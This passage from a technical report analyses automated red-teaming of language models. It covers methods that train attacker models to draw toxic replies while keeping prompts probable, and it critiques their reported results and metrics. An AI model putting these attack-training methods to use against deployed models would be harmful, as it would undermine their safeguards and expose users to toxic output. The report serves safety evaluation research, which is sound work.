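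They report that every method learned to satisfy the gibberish classifier easily, and that most of the text was not gibberish. But all the methods had the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much it reduced the harmfulness of the outputs. The classifier also missed some unnatural prompts. The attacker sometimes wrote instructions that broke off mid-sentence, because one of the target models, Dolly-v2-7B, tended to complete such fragments instead of following them. A gibberish classifier measures whether text looks well formed, which is closer to fluency than perplexity is, but an attacker can exploit it like any other classifier.

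The harm score can fail in the same way. The method found 196 prompts that drew replies counted as toxic from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a refusal-trained model. The printed examples include ordinary questions about careers and sport, and polite but confused answers. One reply denies that college football is a real activity, and the classifier gave it a 51% probability of being toxic. A user could plausibly type these prompts, but the replies are harmless errors, not safety failures.

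Novelty rewards add more weights to tune, which Hong and colleagues list as a limitation. A high success rate can come from a few repeated prompts, so *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate.

### Sampling in proportion to harm and likelihood

If the aim is to sample from a known distribution, an attacker can train for that directly. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, a different group from the one that tested ACAS X, did this with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. This is a method for training a model to produce objects with probability proportional to a given reward. They define the reward of a prompt as

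R(x) = g(x)^(1/β) × p_ref(x)^(1/τ)

Here g(x) is the geometric mean of the toxicity scores of the target model's replies. The constants β and τ control how much harm and likelihood count, respectively, and a smaller constant makes its factor count more. (The paper writes γ for τ, but this report uses γ for the perplexity weight.) When τ = 1, this is the ideal distribution from the KL penalty, with log g(x) as the harm score.

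The difference lies in the training. For each prompt, the attacker tries to reduce

[log Z + log π(x) − log R(x)]²

where Z is a number that it learns along the way. The expression is zero for every prompt only if π(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the distribution that the tester wants. Writing a good prompt too often increases this loss, just as writing it too rarely does, so the attacker has a direct reason not to repeat itself. It can also learn from old prompts in storage and from deliberately random ones, which helps it to explore.

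The balance between harm and likelihood is still hard to set. Lee and colleagues give three prompts with nearly perfect harm scores but very different log probabilities of −83, −88 and −26. Under their reward, the attacker should write the most probable one more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others. Length accounts for part of the gap, since the most probable prompt has 10 words and the others have 16 and 17. But the others' log probabilities are still about twice as negative per word, and they read awkwardly. Lee and colleagues warn that the attacker finds improbable prompts that exploit the classifier if harm has too much weight, and writes natural prompts that don't elicit harmful outputs if likelihood does.

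They therefore added a second stage, which replaces the graded reward with hard limits. They kept every prompt the attacker wrote during training that had a toxicity score above 0.7 and a log probability above −100. They then went back to the original attacker and trained it to imitate these prompts, weighting them equally. All three example prompts pass these limits, so the attacker is no longer trained to favour one of them by a factor of 10²⁴.

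Lee and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters as the attacker. They first fine-tuned it on 3,003 toxic prompts and then trained it against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. They then tested 1,024 of the attacker's prompts on Gemma-2b-it and other models. The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to a toxic result, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Gemma-2b-it, the training target | Llama-2-7B-Chat, not used in training |
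|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 98.45% | 0.00% |
| The same with novelty rewards and an entropy bonus | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GFlowNet | 11.57% | 5.15% |
| GFlowNet and second stage | 85.16% | 27.39% |

Plain reinforcement learning had the highest success rate against the model it was trained to attack, but it produced almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt failed completely on Llama-2. The GFlowNet's prompts were varied but mostly ineffective. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because a model trained to refuse so rarely gives a toxic reply that the attacker has little to learn from. The second stage raised the success rate sevenfold and kept the prompts varied.

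The second stage also discards less toxic prompts and restarts the attacker, and the experiment doesn't separate these changes from the looser likelihood requirement, so the whole increase can't be credited to that requirement. Lee and colleagues also varied the weight β between 0.01 and 1. Without the second stage, the GFlowNet lost either most of its variety or most of its effectiveness, depending on β, but the choice made little difference once the second stage was added. The second stage therefore compensates fairly well for a badly chosen weight, though it adds two limits that someone still has to choose.

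The limit of −100 is also less strict than it looks because it applies to the total log probability, so shorter prompts can have higher perplexity. The maximum is about 150 for a twenty-token prompt and about 22,000 for a ten-token prompt. Some of the successful prompts in the paper read strangely. One asks about the benefits of making fake jackets for shops that sell alcohol, and the reply received a toxicity score of 0.85. The prompt is in fairly good English, but it seems unlikely that a user would send it or that the answer would harm anyone.

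A likelihood term also doesn't protect against a poor harm classifier. When Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier to train an attacker against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attacker learned to write short, readable requests for violence. Llama-2 refused them, but the classifier gave the exchanges toxicity scores of up to 0.96, while Llama Guard, a classifier designed for conversations with AI models, scored them at 0.02 or less. Wichers and colleagues' realism loss reduced this kind of classifier exploitation, but the prompts in Lee and colleagues' test were already readable, so a preference for likely text couldn't exclude them.

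### Drawing prompts from a generative prior

Some recent methods don't train an attacker at all. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses an existing model that has learned the joint probability of prompts and replies. The tester fixes a harmful reply y and draws prompts that would plausibly have come before it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of drawing a prompt x is

p(x | y) = p(x) × p(y | x) / p(y)

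A search for gibberish triggers maximises only p(y | x). This method also includes the prompt's own probability, p(x), which comes from the model that generates the prompts rather than from an added penalty. The distribution has the same form as the KL solution, with log p(y | x) as the harm score and β = 1, so the tester has no weight to tune.

Under the target model, the resulting prompts had perplexities similar to those of harmless messages from two public datasets. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers drew 2,000 prompts and counted the request as a success if any of them led to a harmful reply. The success rate was 100% on three ordinary open models, and 88% on the most resistant of three versions of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training. Optimisation methods applied directly to that model reached 1% at most.

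These figures describe the best of many attempts. If a single draw succeeds with probability a, the chance of at least one success in N draws is

1 − (1 − a)^N

With N = 2,000, even a = 0.005 gives a success rate above 99.9%, although 199 of every 200 prompts fail. Safety training lowers a, so the tester needs more draws, a problem shared by any method that generates prompts and discards most of them. The tester also has to name a harmful reply in advance, so the method can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to specify. The same paper cites follow-up work that raised the success rate further by tuning the generating model towards successful prompts. This tuning moves the model away from the distribution that made its prompts likely, so the tester again has to decide how far to let it move.

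## What did the most direct study of the trade-off do, and what did it find?

Each of these methods requires a choice about how much weight to give likelihood relative to harm. The most direct evidence on the effect of that choice comes from ASTPrompter, the method of Hardy and colleagues. They trained attackers with perplexity penalties of different strengths, then measured how toxic the target's replies became and how probable the prompts remained.

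The paper changed considerably between versions, and its numbers are easy to mix up. The first preprint dates from July 2024. A version from January 2025 measures harm with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, and includes a GPT-2 experiment that isolates the effect of the perplexity penalty. The final version, which Hardy and colleagues published in November 2025, uses Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and its experiments mostly target Llama-3.1 8B, a Meta base model with 8 billion parameters. Scores from the two classifiers aren't equivalent, because Detoxify is biased towards profanity and often misses politely worded hostility, whereas Llama Guard covers several kinds of unsafe content.

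### Steering an ordinary conversation

All the targets are base models, so the attacker has no refusal to get past. Each trial opens with one of 3,103 Reddit messages. Hardy and colleagues kept only those that the classifier rated more likely safe than unsafe, so that any toxicity would come from the attacker and not from the opening. The attacker continues the message, the target continues from there, and the two alternate for three turns. One published exchange, which contains no slurs, opens with a remark about replying to the wrong commenter, moves on to religion, and ends by linking Muslims with terrorism.

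The attacker starts as a copy of the target model, so its text is at first about as probable as the target's own. Training determines how far the attacker diverges from the target.

Write s for the conversation so far, a for the attacker's next piece of text and y for the target's reply. The reward for a turn is

reward = α × r(y) + ζ × r(a, y) − γ × log perplexity(a | s)

The first term is the harm score of the reply alone. The second is the harm score of the attacker's text and the reply together, because some replies are harmful only in context. For example, "I agree" is harmful after a call for violence. The third penalizes prompts to which the target model assigns low probability.

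In the January version, Hardy and colleagues set the weights to α = 1, ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 to make the three terms roughly equal in size. A turn that gets the maximum on both harm scores earns 1.5 more than a completely clean one, enough to offset a difference of 15 in log perplexity. The least probable prompt in the final version's main results has a log perplexity of 14.2. A clearly toxic turn therefore earns more than a clean one almost regardless of how improbable the prompt is, much as a collision took priority over likelihood in the aircraft tests. Likelihood matters mostly when the harm scores are close.

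### Learning from ranked pairs

The attacker is trained only on which of two continuations received the higher reward, not on the reward itself. It generates two continuations of the opening, the target replies to each, and the program ranks the two turns by reward. Both branches then continue. The first turn produces one ranked pair, the second two and the third four, so each opening yields seven pairs. Keeping the lower-ranked branches presumably also trains the attacker to handle conversations that have stayed harmless so far.

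Hardy and colleagues train on these pairs with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a standard method for teaching a language model from preferences. Let a⁺ be the winning continuation and a⁻ the losing one. Let π be the attacker as it is now and p_ref the attacker before training. IPO computes

h = log [π(a⁺ | s) / π(a⁻ | s)] − log [p_ref(a⁺ | s) / p_ref(a⁻ | s)]

which is how far training has shifted the odds towards the winner. It then minimises

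[h − 1/(2β)]²

A larger β means a smaller shift, which keeps the attacker closer to where it started. The January version uses β = 0.01, so the loss is smallest when h = 50, which shifts the odds by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. This restrains the attacker very little, so keeping the prompts likely depends heavily on the perplexity term.

The attacker generates new pairs after each round, so it learns from how the target responds to the attacker's current prompts. Nobody has to collect successful attacks in advance.

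The IPO loss depends on which continuation wins, but not by how much. Suppose two continuations both draw harmless replies. The first has a toxicity score of 0.02 and a log perplexity of 3.4, and the second has 0.01 and 3.0. Leaving out the combined score, the first is ahead by 0.01 on toxicity but behind by 0.04 on the perplexity term, so the second wins. Without the perplexity term, the first would win. IPO training treats this pair the same way as one in which only one reply is full of abuse.

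Pairs like this must be common early in training, when hardly any reply is toxic. Hardy and colleagues point out that the two harm terms are close to zero for most non-toxic text. So even a small γ can determine most of the rankings, and a weight of 0.1 may restrain the attacker far more than one would expect from such a small value.

### What the perplexity term costs

The January version tests this reward by setting its weights to zero one at a time, with GPT-2 as both attacker and target. The table compares three attackers, and its third column gives perplexity, the exponential of the log perplexity in the second.

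| GPT-2 attacker | Mean log perplexity of prompts | Perplexity | Mean toxicity of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.082 | 21.8 | 0.035 |
| Full reward | 3.095 | 22.1 | 0.331 |
| Perplexity term removed | 3.971 | 53.0 | 0.736 |

Training with the full reward made the replies more than nine times as toxic and barely reduced the likelihood of the prompts. Log perplexity rose by 0.013, which makes a typical twenty-token prompt only 1.3 times less probable. Removing the perplexity term from the reward slightly more than doubled that toxicity, but it raised log perplexity by 0.876, which makes a typical twenty-token prompt about 40 million times less probable. In the printed example, the text from the attacker trained without this term soon becomes a list of sexual terms and swear words.

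Under the expected-harm argument, a tester should accept the first gain but reject the second, because doubling a reply's toxicity can't make up for using a prompt that occurs 40 million times less often.

The first gain can come with almost no increase in perplexity because perplexity measures how probable each prompt is, not how often the attacker chooses prompts of that kind. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 equally probable continuations and 35 of them lead to a toxic reply. A model that picks among them at random gets a toxic reply 3.5% of the time. An attacker trained to pick only from those 35 gets one every time, and the average perplexity of its prompts is the same. But without the attacker, the target would still produce one of those 35 continuations only 3.5% of the time, so the attacker's success rate doesn't estimate how often such conversations would ordinarily lead to a toxic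 reply.

By the January version's weights, the attacker trained without the perplexity term should have scored higher on the full reward than the attacker trained with it. It gained 0.405 on the toxicity of the replies and lost only 0.1 × 0.876, or 0.088, on perplexity. Its prompts were evidently more toxic too, so the combined score probably widened its lead. Training on the full reward therefore stopped well short of the attacker that would score best on it. This means the table doesn't show how much toxicity an attacker must give up to keep its prompts likely.

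The ranked pairs are a plausible explanation, because the perplexity term could decide comparisons in which toxicity barely differed. A method that used the size of the reward might have produced a quite different result with the same γ. The 0.331 figure comes from one training method, so prompts this likely may be able to draw more toxicity from GPT-2.

### Checking the headline claims

The abstract of the final version claims an attack success rate 5.1 times higher on Llama-3.1 8B, with inputs 2.1 times more likely. The two numbers are relative to different competitors.

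Hardy and colleagues compare ASTPrompter, at γ = 0.25, with four alternatives. Two are Llama models, one that they fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts (the web sentences described earlier) to write similar text, and one with no extra training. The other two are AdvPrompter, which trains an attacker on its own successful prompts, and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a dataset of messages that people wrote to provoke chatbots. They count a reply or exchange as unsafe if Llama Guard scores it above 0.5.

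| Source of prompts | Mean log perplexity | Perplexity | Unsafe replies | Unsafe exchanges (prompt and reply together) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.667 | 39 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 3.527 | 34 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| Untuned Llama | 3.067 | 21 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 4.415 | 83 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| BAD | 4.275 | 72 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The paper measures the gain in success against the fine-tuned Llama, the best of the alternatives. The results section gives the gain as 5.27 times, which is 39.0 divided by 7.4, and the 5.1 in the abstract seems to be a slightly different version of the same figure. But the fine-tuned Llama's prompts were more likely than ASTPrompter's, by 0.14 in log perplexity, which over twenty tokens makes its typical prompt about 16 times more probable.

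The abstract's "2.1 times more likely" matches the comparison with AdvPrompter, whose perplexity is 2.1 times as high. Hardy and colleagues define likelihood as the inverse of perplexity, so the figure describes an average token rather than a whole prompt. The phrase is correct by that definition but misleading in ordinary English. If each token is 2.1 times as probable, a twenty-token prompt is about 3 million times as probable, so the abstract greatly understates the advantage here.

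There is some doubt about which competitor the figure of 2.1 refers to, because the AdvPrompter and BAD rows in the paper's table have each other's citations. If the citations are right and the names are wrong, 2.1 compares ASTPrompter with human-written prompts, and its advantage over AdvPrompter is 1.8 per token. There is some evidence of a mix-up, though not proof, because the row labelled BAD has almost as few unsafe exchanges as untuned Llama, which is odd for messages that people wrote to cause trouble.

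The factor of five also depends on the measure used. By the mean harm score of the replies, rather than the share of replies scoring above 0.5, ASTPrompter's result is 3.8 times that of the fine-tuned Llama. For the prompt and reply together, the ratio is 3.0 by share and 1.9 by mean score. All of these figures favour ASTPrompter, by a gap too large to dismiss, but each comes from a single seed, so it is unknown how much a second training run would change them.

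The paper's conclusion overstates the results in its table. It says ASTPrompter outperforms all baselines on likelihood, but two of the four baselines produced more likely prompts. It also says perplexity barely changed from that of normal text. That was true of GPT-2 in January, but on Llama, log perplexity rose by 0.6, which makes a typical twenty-token prompt about 160,000 times less probable than one from the untuned model.

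None of the four baselines combines reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from a reference model, as several earlier attackers do, and none uses novelty rewards or GFlowNet training. The results show that ASTPrompter does better than a model that imitates toxic web text, but they do not show whether it elicits more toxicity at a given perplexity than other methods that reward both toxicity and low perplexity.

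### Varying the weight

In the final version, Hardy and colleagues also trained attackers with the weight γ set at values between 0 and 1, and plotted each attacker's mean log perplexity against its rate of unsafe output. Attackers trained with low γ produced more unsafe output but used less probable prompts. They call the resulting curve an efficient frontier, an economics term for the set of options where improving one quantity means giving up some of the other.

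The curve supports the claim that likelihood and harm compete once training pushes hard enough on harm. A tester can also use it to choose a weight, by training several attackers and picking one afterwards. Neither version showed a clear trend linking the weights to the attackers' strategies. The weight therefore seems to control how much toxicity a search finds but not which kind.

As on GPT-2, each further increase in harm seems to require a larger loss of likelihood. Another set of results in the final version includes a second attacker trained from Llama against Llama. Log perplexity was 3.067 for the untuned model, 3.170 for this second attacker and 3.667 for the attacker with γ = 0.25. The mean harm scores of the replies were 0.062, 0.227 and 0.425, respectively. Between the untuned model and the second attacker, the harm score rose by 0.165 and log perplexity by 0.103. Between the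 second attacker and the one with γ = 0.25, the harm score rose by 0.198 and log perplexity by 0.497, which is about four times as much log perplexity per unit of harm.

These three points are only a rough guide, because the two trained attackers came from different experiments, which may have differed in the weight, the training run or the openings. But the points follow the pattern expected from the example of the 1,000 continuations. An attacker first uses the likely prompts that already lead to harm, and has to use less likely ones to cause more harm than those can.

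### Do likely prompts succeed more often or less?

Two of the findings seem to contradict each other. When Hardy and colleagues sorted prompts by perplexity, every method had its highest success rate among the low-perplexity prompts. But when they trained attackers mainly for success, the perplexity of the attackers' prompts rose, although the first finding suggests it should have fallen.

The two findings compare different things. Sorting compares prompts from the same attacker, while varying the weight compares different attackers. For example, two hypothetical attackers might write 100 prompts each, one with a strong perplexity penalty and the other with none.

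| Attacker | Low-perplexity prompts | Success among these | High-perplexity prompts | Success among these | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | 90 | 30% | 10 | 10% | 28% |
| No penalty | 30 | 80% | 70 | 60% | 66% |

Each attacker succeeds more often with its low-perplexity prompts than with its high-perplexity ones. But the attacker without a penalty succeeds more than twice as often overall, and most of its prompts have high perplexity. It has learned to write nastier prompts at both levels of perplexity, and nasty prompts tend to be less probable. Pooling all 200 prompts reverses the pattern, an example of Simpson's paradox. In the pooled set, low-perplexity prompts succeed 42.5% of the time and high-perplexity prompts about 54%.

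Hardy and colleagues explain the first finding by noting that low-perplexity prompts are more likely to be sampled. That would explain why there are more of them, but not why a larger share of them succeed. They also cite research that found simple instructions work best, but this is hard to apply to base models continuing a Reddit thread, because they have received no instructions.

The structure of the conversations suggests another explanation. A prompt's perplexity here depends on the earlier turns. Once a conversation has become abusive, more abuse is easy to predict, and the target is also more likely to reply with abuse. Earlier abuse would then cause both the low perplexity and the success, even if likely prompts had no advantage. Comparing prompts within the same turn, after similar conversations, would test this.

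The paper concludes from the two findings that optimising only perplexity or only success makes attacks less effective. This is surely right for perplexity, since an attacker optimised only for likelihood isn't rewarded for causing harm. But the claim about success conflicts with the GPT-2 experiment, in which removing the perplexity term more than doubled the toxicity of the replies. On this evidence, including perplexity doesn't find more failures, so the case for it has to rest on the relevance of the failures it finds.

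### How toxic are the prompts themselves?

Many of ASTPrompter's prompts are likely under the target model but still vile. Hardy and colleagues describe three strategies that their January attackers used repeatedly: political topics such as abortion and gun control, sexual content (often violent), and profanity. If the first turn contained none of these, at least one usually appeared by the third.

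The reward encourages this. The combined score, r(a, y), is meant to catch replies that become harmful in context, but an attacker can also raise it by writing something toxic itself, whatever the target replies. In the final results, the classifier flagged 57.1% of exchanges and 39.0% of replies. So in at least 18% of cases, it flagged the exchange but not the reply. Some of these replies may be harmful in context, and others are probably harmless replies to toxic prompts.

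In the January experiment, the attacker depended heavily on the reward for combined toxicity. When Hardy and colleagues removed it and rewarded toxicity only in GPT-2's replies, the mean toxicity of those replies fell from 0.331 to 0.051, not much above the 0.035 for the untuned attacker.

GPT-2 may seldom turn toxic unless the prompt is toxic first, or the attacker may have failed to find the exceptions. Toxic replies are so rare at the start that a reward for them alone gives the attacker little to learn from, whereas the combined score rewards it as soon as its own text becomes toxic. Writing toxic prompts may then have helped it learn to elicit toxic replies. The attacker also received some training on RealToxicityPrompts, which would have pushed it further towards toxic prompts. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't prove that harmless-looking prompts fail.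 It does show that ASTPrompter, as built, succeeded mostly by steering conversations towards toxicity and then measuring whether the target followed.

The Reddit openings are harmless by the classifier's standard, but the attacker's text, which draws the reply, often isn't. This weakens the claim that the method finds failures in ordinary use. Replying with abuse to a user who wrote abuse is a different kind of failure from replying with abuse to a user who asked about a recipe. Subtracting the prompt's toxicity from the reward would target the second kind directly, as Jones and colleagues' search did with a separate reward for non-toxic prompts.

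Averaging over turns can also make an abusive conversation look more probable than it is. Suppose the attacker's first turn switches abruptly from the weather to abuse and has a log perplexity of 5.0, while the next two continue in the same tone with log perplexities of 2.2 each. The average is 3.13, close to that of GPT-2's trained attacker, even though the whole conversation depends on the first turn, which has a perplexity of 148. The original form of adaptive stress testing avoids this by adding log probabilities instead of averaging them.

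A low perplexity score from a small model also doesn't guarantee readable text. In an example from the January version, a GPT-2 attacker with the full reward produced a rambling stream of insults when another GPT-2 was both the target and the scoring model. When the larger GPT-2 XL filled both roles, the same kind of attacker wrote a fairly coherent complaint about tax breaks for the rich. Hardy and colleagues conclude that perplexity matches people's sense of fluency more closely as the scoring model grows.

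### The attacker matters more than the target

Hardy and colleagues also tested whether attackers trained against one model work on others. They trained one attacker from each of four base models, using a frozen copy of the same model as the target, then ran each attacker against all four models. The table gives the mean harm score of the target's replies, with averages added.

| Attacker trained from | Llama-3.1 8B as target | Mistral 7B as target | Qwen 7B as target | TinyLlama as target | Average |
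|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.227 | 0.205 | 0.238 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.758 | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.706 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.231 | 0.217 | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.236 |
| TinyLlama | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Average | 0.307 | 0.310 | 0.315 | 0.299 | |

The attacks transfer very well, as results hardly change with the target model, but they differ more than tenfold depending on the attacker. The paper's introduction gives the range of unsafe content as 22% to 75.8%, which matches the Llama and Mistral attackers against their own models but omits TinyLlama's 6.6%. Against Llama, the trained TinyLlama attacker scored 0.070, barely better than the 0.062 an untuned copy of Llama scored in the main comparison.

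Hardy and colleagues suspect that the Mistral attacker did so well because Mistral's developers, unlike Meta, had not filtered its training data or added other safeguards at that stage. They take the result as a sign that such safeguards matter. But if the safeguards made a model harder to attack, Mistral should have been the weakest target and Llama a stronger one. As targets, Mistral averaged 0.310 and Llama 0.307, and three of the four attackers did slightly worse against Mistral than against Llama.

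The explanation makes more sense as a claim about attackers. A model that has read more toxic text may learn to write it more quickly, and any base model will then continue in the same tone. If so, Llama's safeguards made it a less capable attacker but did little to protect it as a target, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Each attacker was trained only once, so the result may also be due to luck. The Mistral run may have found a productive strategy early and kept to it.

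Such uniform results make it hard to compare models. The four targets come from different developers and range from 1.1 to about 8 billion parameters, yet their average scores differ by less than 0.02. Either the targets are equally prone to continuing abusive text, or the test mostly measures how much abusive text the attacker writes. Giving every target the same fixed set of prompts, sorted by toxicity, could show which explanation is right.

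Against Llama, the Mistral attacker's prompts had a log perplexity of 3.229 and drew replies with a mean harm score of 0.701, compared with 3.667 and 0.425 for the Llama attacker from the main comparison (γ = 0.25). The Mistral attacker's prompts were thus more probable under Llama and drew much more harmful replies. The efficient frontier that Hardy and colleagues traced by varying γ therefore shows only the best results their training got from one starting model, and a better attacker can move well beyond it. A tester can't use such a curve to judge how much harm they give up by insisting on likely prompts unless they know how good the attacker was.

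Perplexity also depends on which model scores the prompts. Prompts from the Llama attacker had a perplexity of about 24 when Llama was the target and about 8 when Qwen was. Part of that gap may come from differences between the conversations, because each target wrote its own replies.

Hardy and colleagues tested no refusal-trained models in the final version of the paper. They present the method as a tool for models that have only been pretrained, and leave combining it with methods for instruction-following models to future work. The first gain in toxicity required only a small drop in likelihood, but this may not hold for refusal-trained models. A base model given a few lines of abuse will often produce more, because abusive text usually continues that way. A chat model has been trained to respond differently, so an attacker may have to use much less likely text, or find a different kind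 of likely text, to get a harmful reply.

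## Are prompts that a model finds likely the ones that people write?

A search that gives up harm to keep its prompts probable gains realism only if probable prompts are the ones users send. The expected-harm argument takes this for granted. Write u(x) for the chance that a user's message is x, and p_ref(x) for the probability that the scoring model gives x. The argument needs u(x) h(x), where h(x) is the chance of a harmful reply, but a low-perplexity search works with p_ref(x) h(x). The two are related by

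u(x) h(x) = p_ref(x) h(x) × [u(x) / p_ref(x)]

so a tester can swap one for the other only if the ratio in brackets is about the same for every prompt the search might choose.

Hardy and colleagues recommend prompts that the target model finds probable because they consider these more likely to come up in harmless use. For prompts written by users, this follows only if users write like the model. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) assume that speakers draw their sentences from one distribution, and treat the language model as an imperfect approximation of it.

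In Hardy and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1 8B, messages that people wrote to provoke chatbots had a mean log perplexity of 4.275, compared with 3.067 for the model's own continuations. Over twenty tokens, that difference makes the typical human message about 31 billion times less probable than the typical continuation. If two labels in the paper's table are indeed swapped, the human figure is 4.415 and the difference is larger.

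The comparison is imperfect because the provocations come from different conversations than the Reddit threads that Llama continued. The decoding method also affects how probable a model's text is, and can even reverse which text is more probable.

### Why human text isn't the most probable text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents in several ways. They then used the same model to compare the perplexity of these continuations with that of human text.

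| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts stuck in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| GPT-2, always taking the most probable next token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| GPT-2, beam search (tracks 16 candidates and keeps the most probable) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| GPT-2, sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| GPT-2, sampling from the top 95% of probability | 13.13 | 0.36% |

When GPT-2 sampled freely, its text was less probable than human text, so human text does not always have the higher perplexity. But the two methods that searched for the most probable text produced output far more predictable than human text, and much of it was repetitive.

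Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the cause lies in language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious and so rarely write many predictable words in a row. If so, a larger model would not close the gap.

Repetitive text gets a low perplexity because a model uses earlier text to predict what comes next. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase usually becomes more probable each time it recurs, even if it was chosen at random. Suppose a five-token phrase appears four times, with perplexities of 50, 5, 1.5 and 1.1. The whole text then has a perplexity of 4.5, which would be lower than that of most sensible questions.

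Meister and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the most probable outcome can still be very rare. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10²⁸ of those mixed sequences, and together they come up 8% of the time, while 100 heads comes up about once in 10²² attempts. Similarly, the most probable prompt of a given length can be more probable than any ordinary message and still almost never be sent.

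This holds even if the scoring model matches users perfectly. Information theory calls the sequences that do turn up typical. Their log probability per symbol is close to the average for the source, which is its entropy with the sign reversed. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that human-like text y satisfies

H(q) − ε ≤ −log q(y) ≤ H(q) + ε

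where q is the language model, H(q) is the average of −log q(y) over texts drawn from the model, and ε is some small margin. Text can therefore be too probable as well as too improbable.

In a test on stories and news summaries, five people rated each of more than 3,000 texts. Human-written texts and the best-rated model texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated texts were mostly too probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy also had significantly higher ratings than those outside that range.

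Perplexity can identify extreme cases but may be of little use for judging texts in the normal range. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, two sets of stories had perplexities of about 7 and 26, yet raters gave both an average of 4.13. The human-written stories had a perplexity of about 16 and a rating of 4.12. All these experiments used English and small models from before 2022, and none used messages to chatbots.

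For a tester, the obvious remedy is to penalise distance from normal perplexity instead of perplexity itself:

score(x) = r(x) − γ × |log perplexity(x) − m|

Here m is the average log perplexity of real messages, and the harm score r(x) and the weight γ are as before. With m set to the human value in the table above, the penalty would be 2.11γ for a text with a perplexity of 1.5 and 0.61γ for one with a perplexity of 22.73. The ordinary penalty is larger for the second text.

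A KL penalty already helps keep prompts typical. If every prompt were equally harmful, the ideal attacker under a KL penalty would sample from the reference model and so mostly write typical text, whereas under a plain perplexity penalty it would keep repeating the single text with the lowest perplexity.

The prompts from ASTPrompter's main attacker were less probable than Llama's own text. But the attacker trained from Qwen 7B wrote prompts with a log perplexity of 1.170 when Qwen was also the target, which is a perplexity of only 3.2. That is low enough to suspect repetition or stock phrases, but it doesn't prove either without a figure for untuned Qwen to compare it with.

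### Ordinary messages that look improbable

Many real messages contain text that no model could predict. Suppose a user pastes a video link and asks for a summary, and the link ends in eleven random characters, each one of 64 possible symbols. Unless the model has seen the link before, its chance of predicting all eleven is at best about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁹. If those characters take up eight tokens, their perplexity is about 300. If they follow twelve ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 6.7, the whole message has a perplexity of 31. Order numbers, passwords and file names have the same effect, and a perplexity filter may block such messages by mistake.

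Typing errors also raise perplexity, because a misspelling usually breaks a common word into several fragments, and a model trained mainly on edited text assigns that sequence a low probability. Yet "recieve" is much more common in chat messages than in an encyclopaedia.

Code and pasted data can have low or high perplexity. A long table or a standard program is repetitive, so each line helps the model predict the next, but an error log full of memory addresses is hard to predict. A tester who assumes that unusual-looking text has high perplexity will often be wrong.

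Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages. A model has usually seen less text in a rarer language, so its predictions are worse, which raises perplexity. But its vocabulary may also split that language into more and smaller tokens, which can lower perplexity because the remaining pieces of a word are often easy to guess once it has begun. If two messages with the same meaning both have a total log probability of −60, but one takes 20 tokens and the other 40, their perplexities are about 20 and 4.5, even though the model assigns them the same probability.

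For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and published about a million conversations from users who agreed to share them. English made up 53% of the turns, Chinese 13% and Russian 12%. User messages averaged 296 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,609, so a minority must have been very long, probably because users pasted in documents. The six-token prompts that Wichers and colleagues searched for have little in common with such messages.

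### How the scoring model changes the ranking

Two testers who both prefer probable prompts may still choose different ones if they score them with different models. In Hardy and colleagues' transfer tests, each target scored the prompts it received. The Qwen attacker's prompts were the most probable under all four targets, but the TinyLlama attacker's ranked second under Llama-3.1 8B and last under Mistral 7B. These changes in rank are suggestive at best, because some of the differences were tiny and each target had written its own part of the conversation.

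All four were base models. Chat training could matter more, because developers usually train a chat model to predict only the assistant's replies, so the probability it gives a user's message is a by-product. The result also depends on whether the tester places the prompt after the marker that opens a user's turn, which leads the model to treat it as a message to a chatbot rather than the start of a document.

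A tester with a sample of real messages can check which scoring model comes closest to users. The average of −log p_ref(x) over messages drawn from u is

H(u) + KL(u ‖ p_ref)

The entropy of users' messages, H(u), is the same whichever model scores them, so any difference between two models' averages is a difference in their divergence from the user distribution. The tester should compare totals per message, since models may split text into tokens differently.

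To compare datasets, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B separately on several collections of conversations, then measured how well each version predicted the opening messages in the others. The version trained on WildChat predicted messages in Open Assistant and ShareGPT better than every other version except the one trained on the collection being tested. So training on real messages from one service can help a model predict messages elsewhere. There would be more reason to call an attacker's prompts realistic if the attacker had to stay close to such a model rather than to an untuned base model.

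### What people send to chatbots

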